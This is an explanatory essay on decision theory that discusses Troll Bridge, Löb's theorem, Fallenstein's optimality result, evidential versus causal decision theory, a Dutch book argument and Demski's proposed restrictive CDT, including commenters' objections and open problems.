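No proof-based theory does best on every fair problem, but Fallenstein proved a weaker positive result. For every provably extensional problem, we can add some true axioms to PA so that a proof-based agent gets the best payoff any agent could get on that problem. Fallenstein had earlier proved a related result, with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares, for agents that search only for proofs of limited length.

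The proof uses the fact that an extensional problem has a fixed table of payoffs, which the added axioms specify. In the two-button problem, the axioms are that a program that always presses left gets 0 and one that always presses right gets +10. PA can prove that equal actions bring equal payoffs, so with these axioms the agent can prove that pressing right would give it +10.

The agent also can't be misled by a spurious proof that some action pays even more. If it found one, it would take that action, and because its axioms are true, what it proved about the payoff would be true. It would get more than the highest payoff in the table, which is impossible.

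For the logical Troll Bridge, the table lists a payoff of 0 for staying, which PA already proves, and +10 for a program that always crosses. The second entry is correct exactly when PA is consistent, so the axiom the theorem requires is the one that turned PA into PA+1. Each table that Fallenstein's theorem covers follows from some system in the sequence PA+1, PA+2 and so on. From that system onwards, every agent in the sequence chooses optimally on that problem.

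The theorem doesn't cover the problem in which a troll blows up the bridge if PA proves that the agent won't cross, because that problem isn't provably extensional. The same axiom still works there. If the PA+1 agent crosses, it has found a proof that made it cross. PA can verify this, so PA proves that the agent crosses. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that the agent won't cross, so the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. PA+1 can formalize this argument, so its agent crosses.

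The theorem guarantees an optimal agent for each problem, but not a single agent that is optimal for all of them. The agent that solves the two-button problem uses more axioms than T, so it is a different theory with its own evil problem. Someone also has to know which axioms to add, and for a hard problem that may amount to solving it in advance. The theorem does establish that, on provably extensional problems, a proof-based agent fails only because it lacks information. Once it has the true payoffs, its reasoning about itself doesn't stop it from choosing optimally.

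### What a tailor-made failure can tell us

If every theory loses on some fair problem, a theory's loss on the problem built around it isn't a reason to prefer another theory. CDT loses when the boxes are filled according to CDT, and EDT loses when they are filled according to EDT. Together, these results don't show which theory is better, though someone who saw only the first might conclude that CDT was defective.

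One commenter hoped to avoid this with a theory that tells an agent to identify the kind of problem it faces, then use whichever theory does well on that kind. Such a theory might do better on a long list of known problems. But it would still make definite recommendations, and someone could fill a pair of boxes according to them.

Other commenters thought that how likely agents were to meet a problem mattered more than whether it was fair. Predictors that simulate the agent in front of them may well be more common than predictors that simulate a TDT agent and then offer the result to a different agent. If so, a theory could earn more overall despite doing worse on the evil problem designed against it. But constructing an evil problem gives no evidence about how common each kind of predictor is.

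Comparisons of decision theories are more informative when the rules of the problem don't depend on any theory's recommendations. In the Adversarial Offer, for instance, the seller predicts what each buyer will choose, and any buyer may decline. So a buyer who loses money can't object that the seller filled the boxes based on someone else's choice.

The logical Troll Bridge is tailor-made in one respect, since the troll has to check the same system that the agent uses for its proofs. As with the two buttons, a one-line program gets +10 where the targeted agent gets 0. But Fallenstein's second question, about what would have happened if this agent had acted differently, is harder to settle at the bridge. With the two buttons, T would have got 0 whichever button it pressed, both according to PA and by common sense. At the bridge, PA proves that the agent would have got −10 by crossing, while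 most people would say +10, because walking onto a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent also has no sign that something is wrong. Fallenstein makes this point about a version of the 5-and-10 problem that works like the troll who checks whether PA has proved that the agent won't cross. In a contrasting problem, one action is rewarded if PA is consistent and the other if it isn't. The agent then can't prove what either action leads to, so it falls back on its default, and nobody would expect it to choose well. At the logical Troll Bridge, as in Fallenstein's version of the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can prove exactly one payoff for each action. It can prove −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it stays. That choice is optimal judged by what the agent can prove about its own actions. The dispute is therefore about whether those proofs are the right guide to what would happen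 if it crossed, and this can remain unsettled even if the problem passes every test of fairness.

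## Is Troll Bridge evidence against evidential decision theory?

An evidential agent judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the outcome, so it will not cross if it has a proof that crossing yields −10, however good the odds otherwise look.

Proof-based decision theory works in much the same way, by adding "the agent crosses" to the axioms of PA and seeing what follows. *Troll Bridge* suggests that it is a version of EDT, since both treat the agent's own action as if it were an observation. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this approach the inferential theory of counterfactuals and expects almost any version of it to fail at the bridge. An agent that evaluates crossing by supposing that it crosses has to accept the result of the Löbian proof, because "If I cross, the bridge blows up" and "I cross" together imply that the bridge blows up.

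This resembles Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT recommends "managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be a good sign, even if it does no good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but deny that Newcomb's problem establishes it, because other theories, including functional decision theory, give the same verdict there as EDT. Troll Bridge looks like a clearer case, since the agent gives up 10 points to avoid an action that would be a sign that its logic is inconsistent.

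### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

Suppose one person in ten has the lesion, and everyone who has it gets cancer. Ninety percent of people with the lesion smoke, as do 10 percent of people without it. Smoking adds 10 points and cancer subtracts 100. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 1.2 percent of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining about −1.2, so EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, the chance of having the lesion is 10 percent either way, so smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10, and CDT recommends smoking. EDT's advice seems silly, because giving up cigarettes doesn't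 remove the lesion.

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| Action the fault leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm the fault also leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| Reason for not acting | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies the inconsistency |
| What seems wrong with that reason | Abstaining doesn't remove the lesion | Staying doesn't make the logic consistent |

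Defenders of EDT answer the Smoking Lesion by arguing that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which they can notice before they decide. If smokers and non-smokers with the same craving are equally likely to have the lesion, then smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking.

Demski isn't satisfied with how the Smoking Lesion is set up either, and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The craving defence seems to have no equivalent at the bridge, because an inconsistency in PA produces no symptom that the agent can check for before it acts. The agent can search for a contradiction, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. The link between crossing and the fault also follows from the agent's own code, rather than from statistics about other people that might not apply to this agent.

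### Eisenstat's argument for causal decision theory

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. He used "CDT" broadly, for any theory that evaluates actions with counterfactuals, whether these rest on physical causes, some logical equivalent or something else. Demski didn't accept the argument for a long time. A causal agent at the bridge needs to know what would happen if it crossed, and nobody had a correct rule for such logical counterfactuals. Eisenstat himself had refuted a proposal to base them on proof length.

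Demski gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think a rule was necessary. The axioms of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow to add up to 1, but forecasters can otherwise disagree about how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise impose a few coherence conditions and allow rational agents to differ on everything else.

Demski calls the minimal version permissive CDT. Its basic axiom is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were true, then A is true. An agent can therefore test the belief that crossing would yield +10 by crossing. Its beliefs about actions it doesn't take are loosely constrained, and it may take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It always takes the action with the highest counterfactual value and has no chicken rule or forced exploration, so it experiments only when the information seems worth what it gives up.

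A permissive agent can cross the bridge. The Löbian proof works only if the agent would refuse to cross after proving that crossing yields −10. A permissive agent could prove this and still hold that crossing would yield +10, because its counterfactuals don't have to follow its proofs. It might then cross by choice, and the troll would leave the bridge intact.

But a permissive agent may also believe that crossing would yield −10 and refuse to cross, so the theory allows the right answer without requiring it. An argument against EDT on this basis must also establish that refusing is an error, and that some constraint on counterfactuals can rule out foolish ones without reintroducing that error.

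### Is the agent right about itself?

Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* deny that the agent makes an error. One gives a sensible-sounding version of its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I had better not cross.

Another commenter argues that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, since an agent with its source code crosses only if PA is inconsistent. The disappointing outcome doesn't show that any step in its reasoning was wrong. An agent designed to act only when certain that its logic was consistent would never act, even if it reasoned correctly.

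The same commenter defends the stranger idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. Suppose someone who reasons with PA sees a ball stop and also sees it keep rolling. PA would then be inconsistent, so in that sense its consistency depends on the ball. We dismiss the example because we are sure this can't happen, but the agent has no proof that its logic is consistent. Demski replied that the agent doesn't need one, because PA proves that the ball won't both stop and not stop. PA can't prove that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, but that is a different sentence.

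Demski had two objections to the agent's reasoning. It seemed absurd to him for the agent to be certain of an explosion when, in a sense, its only reason for believing in the explosion is that it already believes in it. He also objected that agents that reason this way get poor results. He did not find it absurd from the outset that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA proves it won't do.

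The commenter who said that an outside observer should expect an explosion thought the agent itself should reason differently, considering only what crossing would cause and ignoring whatever else crossing would imply. A critic tested this with a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. The agent could reason, "If I cross, I must have proved the bridge safe, so it is safe." This seems sensible, but the proposal forbids it. The reply was that the agent doesn't need this argument, since Löb's theorem already provides a proof that this bridge is safe.

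The critic then suggested a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. This doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an agent knows that an ordinary bridge is unsafe and that the agent itself won't cross. It also knows that the bridge is safe if and only if it crosses, because "the bridge is safe" and "the agent crosses" are both false, but it still shouldn't cross.

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raised a different doubt, that the problem might have little bearing on real agents. In formal logic a single contradiction implies everything, and no real agent has perfectly consistent beliefs. Demski answered that the argument also applies to probabilistic agents whose expectations respect logic.

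### The chess move

The longest exchange about whether the agent is mistaken concerns chess. Demski imagines a player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence, so the move would probably fail. Demski considers this a mistake because the player should work out where the move leads before judging whether it is foolish.

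The commenter defended the player. A player with good evidence for the checkmate but no proof may reasonably rely on the rule that queen sacrifices usually fail. Skill can also vary from day to day, so a player who has just made several bad moves should be careful about moves that look especially attractive to bad players, and can work this out in advance.

Demski conceded that it makes sense to expect more foolish moves after a foolish-looking one, and that if the agent at the bridge is doing the same thing, its reasoning makes sense too. But he maintained that the inference is unreasonable when the move looks foolish only because of the later mistakes it supposedly predicts.

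For example, suppose a player has a bad day one day in five and can't tell which kind of day it is. The sacrifice wins 90 percent of the time on good days and 10 percent on bad days, while a safe move wins half the time on any day. On bad days the player makes the sacrifice 80 percent of the time. If the player distrusts the sacrifice and makes it on only 10 percent of good days, two-thirds of all sacrifices happen on bad days. Sacrifices then win only about 37 percent of the time, less often than the safe move, so the distrust seems justified. If the player instead makes the sacrifice on every good day, only one in six sacrifices happens on a bad day, and sacrifices win about 77 percent of the time.

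Each habit produces evidence in its own favour, much like the beliefs of the learners that explored at random. The player has no reason to prefer the distrustful habit, and does worse with it. At the bridge, an agent that respects logic has no such choice, because Löb's theorem commits it to the pessimistic belief.

By the end of the exchange, Demski thought the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player. He still thought the probabilistic agent, which can take a calculated risk, was completely wrong, because even if it suspected that crossing was foolish, it shouldn't have been certain. He also said that he had defended EDT at length against objections like the chess example, but that those defences don't work for Troll Bridge.

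### The Dutch book

If EDT's expectations are at fault, the obvious remedy is to let an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differ from its conditional expectation, which is the payoff it expects on learning that it took the action. Demski also argues against this remedy in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, using a Dutch book against any agent whose two expectations differ. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss.

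Suppose an agent thinks that crossing would earn it 10 points, but would expect −10 if it learned that it had crossed. It hasn't yet worked out what it will do, and gives crossing a probability of 0.1. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that is worth nothing unless it crosses. If it crosses, the ticket is worth 10 points minus the agent's score from the bridge, so 20 points after an explosion and 0 after a safe crossing.

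1. Before the decision, the agent treats its own action like any other uncertain event. It values the ticket at 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and buys it for 1 point.
2. When it decides, it uses its counterfactual expectations. If it were to cross, it would get +10 and the ticket would pay nothing. If it were to stay, the ticket would also pay nothing.
3. The bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for half a point. The agent sells, whether it is going to cross or stay.

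The agent has lost half a point and gained nothing in return. The bookmaker needed to know only the agent's expectations and probabilities, so it didn't win through inside information. The agent also learned nothing between the two deals that could justify changing its mind.

Demski's argument is related to one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which a buyer who follows causal decision theory pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. Their seller has to predict what the buyer will choose, while Demski's bookmaker doesn't have to predict anything but needs an agent with two different expectations for the same action.

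The agent must also assign the action a nonzero probability. If the agent were certain that it wouldn't cross, it would pay nothing for the ticket. At a probability of 0.01, the ticket would be worth only 0.2 points to it, so the bookmaker could take less. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to agents that are uncertain.

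One critic argued that the Dutch book fails if the uncertainty comes from forced exploration. Suppose the agent always chooses to stay and crosses only when exploration forces it to. It may sell the ticket back only when it stays, when the ticket is worthless, and keep it when it crosses, so it has no guaranteed loss. Demski accepts that this agent avoids a sure loss, but says CDT still gives bad advice because it recommends selling the ticket whatever the agent does.

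Eisenstat supported something like permissive CDT for some time but eventually accepted Demski's argument. A permissive agent is allowed to two-box in Newcomb's problem because it thinks two-boxing would pay more, even though it would expect less money if it learned that it had two-boxed. The Dutch book exploits this kind of difference between the two expectations.

Taken alone, this seems to vindicate EDT, because the simplest way to make the two expectations agree is to use the conditional expectation for both. But an agent that does this refuses to cross the bridge.

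### Demski's proposal

Demski's proposed solution is that the two expectations should agree in every situation the agent actually faces, without being the same calculation. They can then differ under a hypothesis that turns out to be false. The Löbian proof starts from such a hypothesis, namely that PA has proved that crossing yields −10.

His simplest example is an agent that decides by counterfactual values, which happen to be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Its conditional expectations happen to be the same. The Löbian proof now fails:

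1. Assume that PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".
2. Under this assumption, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
3. The counterfactual value doesn't depend on the conditional expectation, so it is still +10.
4. The agent therefore crosses because crossing looks best, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the payoff is +10.
5. So a proof that crossing pays −10 would not make crossing pay −10, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

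Since the Löbian proof fails, nothing lowers the conditional expectation. Both expectations stay at +10, so the bookmaker has no difference between them to exploit. If the troll checks whether PA is consistent, an agent that is 99 percent sure that PA is consistent could instead assign 9.8 to both.

Unlike the capped betting market, this agent gives proved sentences probability 1, but it doesn't let every proof determine what it does.

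The example shows that an agent can satisfy both demands, but it doesn't explain where the +10 comes from. A commenter objected that it isn't reasonable to just have the agent believe in the +10 and never revise it. Demski replied that agents should learn their counterfactuals from experience. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges should come to expect +10. If its counterfactual and conditional expectations keep differing, it has a reason to try the action and find out which is right. Demski therefore expects the two to converge if the agent cares enough about the future and isn't worried about irreversible harm.

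He is looking for a theory he calls restrictive CDT. Its constraints would have to make the two expectations agree in the long run without forcing counterfactuals to follow every proof.

### Can a troll target this proposal?

A troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, nobody should cross, and there is no dilemma.

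This seems too quick if the troll compares two expectations. A one-line program that always crosses has no expectations to compare, so it would still get +10. The Löbian proof would also still work. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the restrictive agent's conditional expectation would be −10. It could then cross only if its counterfactual value were different, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge.

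At the original bridge, though, an agent that doesn't let the proof guide its choice crosses safely, and its experience confirms that it was right. Here, the same agent would be blown up every time it crossed. Even permissive CDT requires an agent's beliefs about crossing to match what happens when it crosses, so this agent would have to revise its beliefs and would then have good reason to stay.

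A commenter called chantiel tried to show that the problem defeats every theory of counterfactuals. In the first attempt, the troll counts the agent's reason for crossing as bad if crossing is provably bad. The Löbian proof then works whatever counterfactuals the agent uses. Demski replied that this definition begs the question by assuming that an agent must evaluate actions by what it can prove. Such a troll would be expected to punish agents that evaluate actions differently. It is more surprising that the troll also punishes agents whose counterfactuals do follow proofs, including evidential agents.

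Chantiel's second attempt used Demski's own standard, that counterfactuals should match reality. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a counterfactual that doesn't match:

1. Assume that PA proves crossing pays −10.
2. Assume that the agent crosses. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it acted on a counterfactual that doesn't match reality. Both are bad reasons, so the bridge blows up.
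3. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

Demski found the error in the second step. A counterfactual of +10 is wrong only if crossing actually yields −10. At this point, the argument assumes only that PA proves this, and PA can't in general infer "X" from "X is provable". The step therefore assumes the argument's conclusion. Chantiel agreed that the step was wrong.

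Demski also said that if the proof had worked, he would have accepted that crossing does blow up agents like his, kept his theory, and resigned himself to never crossing such bridges.

Chantiel still worried about an agent that could prove its counterfactual wrong and act on it anyway, and questioned whether its counterfactuals could be trusted elsewhere. Demski said that allowing this behavior was the sacrifice he was making to solve the problem. Any solution must do something similar, since an agent whose expectations follow every proof will refuse to cross. He added that a counterfactual that conflicts with a proof is logically wrong, but not necessarily wrong about what happens. The agent he describes would never find such a proof, so the conflict would remain hypothetical.

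A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raised a harder challenge. If the agent works out its counterfactuals in some other logical system, X, a troll can check the consistency of X instead of that of PA. If X is strong enough for Löb's theorem, the original argument works with X in place of PA, and the agent refuses to cross. So separating counterfactuals from ordinary reasoning helps only if X also lacks something that PA has. The commenter added that if we knew what that was, we could leave it out of the agent's ordinary logic and wouldn't need two systems.

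Demski intended X to be so weak that the argument couldn't begin. But he agreed it was a serious concern that a system that doesn't begin with logic could come to believe something like PA and then be just as vulnerable. He thought his own proposal could also fail if the agent had the wrong starting beliefs. He was widening the definition of a rational agent so that one could cross the bridge, but he couldn't rule out rational agents that don't.

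Troll Bridge is limited as evidence against EDT, because a causal agent that derives its counterfactuals in a strong logic is as vulnerable as an evidential one, and an evidential agent avoids the problem if its expectations follow logic loosely enough. The problem seems to come from letting every proof about an action determine the value the agent assigns to it. EDT does this whenever its probabilities respect logic, whereas CDT neither requires nor forbids it.

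### What remains unbuilt

Demski wrote in 2021 that the problem of counterfactuals felt "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out, but he said he hadn't constructed a solution. The main thing missing is the constraints for restrictive CDT, and his example from Newcomb's problem shows why they are hard to find.

Suppose the transparent box holds 1 point, and a perfect predictor puts 10 points in the opaque box if it foresees one-boxing. Most of the money in an agent's betting market belongs to traders whose bets are based on physical causation, and they predict that two-boxing would always earn 1 point more than one-boxing. A rival trader predicts that one-boxing would earn 10 points and two-boxing would earn 1. The rival's prediction is correct for whichever action the agent takes, so the rival should make money.

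The rival doesn't seem to win, because the market never refunds bets on counterfactuals. When the agent takes one box and gets 10, the dominant traders conclude that two-boxing would have paid 11. Nothing ever tests this, so the price can stay near 11, and the rival loses what it bet on a payoff of 1. Demski had not proved that this always happens, but had tried and failed to find a way for the rival to win.

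Eisenstat once defended the resulting belief as reasonable. An agent that prefers two-boxing takes one box only as an experiment, so it may suspect that the predictor fills the box for experimenters and would leave it empty for anyone who took one box by choice. All its evidence fits this suspicion. A learning rule that corrects the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem might therefore mislead it if the predictor did reward exploration.

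Demski's alternative is to use refundable bets, but to build them differently. Suppose the market gives crossing a probability of 0.5 and a safe crossing a probability of 0.45. A trader can make a conditional bet on safety by combining two ordinary purchases:

- one share of "the agent crosses safely", for 45 cents
- nine-tenths of a share of "the agent stays", also for 45 cents

The trader pays 90 cents and gets $1 if the agent crosses safely, nothing if the bridge explodes, and the 90 cents back if the agent stays. This price reflects a 90 percent chance of safety given that the agent crosses. But if PA proves that crossing ends in an explosion, the first share becomes worthless at once and this conditional probability falls to zero.

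Demski suggests selling the same bet as a single contract that traders can't split. There would then be no separate share that a proof could make worthless. Traders who bet against safety because of the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and was blown up. If that never happened, the price could stay high and the agent could keep crossing. Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack". The proposal also departs from the usual definition of conditional probability, and the agent would probably still need a chicken rule.

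Even if the contracts worked, someone would still have to show what the agent learns from them. Demski expects any guarantee about this learning to assume that no action does irreversible harm, since he doesn't want to force the agent to try everything. Trolls could also interfere with the learning. For example, Diffractor's troll, which punishes crossing for information, would keep both of a pessimistic agent's expectations at −10.

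Another open question was whether an agent that can modify itself would keep such a decision theory, a property called tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. The paper notes that Löb's theorem had seriously obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but that Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. These results address trust between an agent and its later versions, and don't supply the missing constraints on counterfactuals.

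Later readers of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and apparently got no answer. One commenter offered to write up a theory under which an agent would cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but said it had no account of learning or tiling. People were still citing the post in January 2026, but no complete version of restrictive CDT seems to have appeared.
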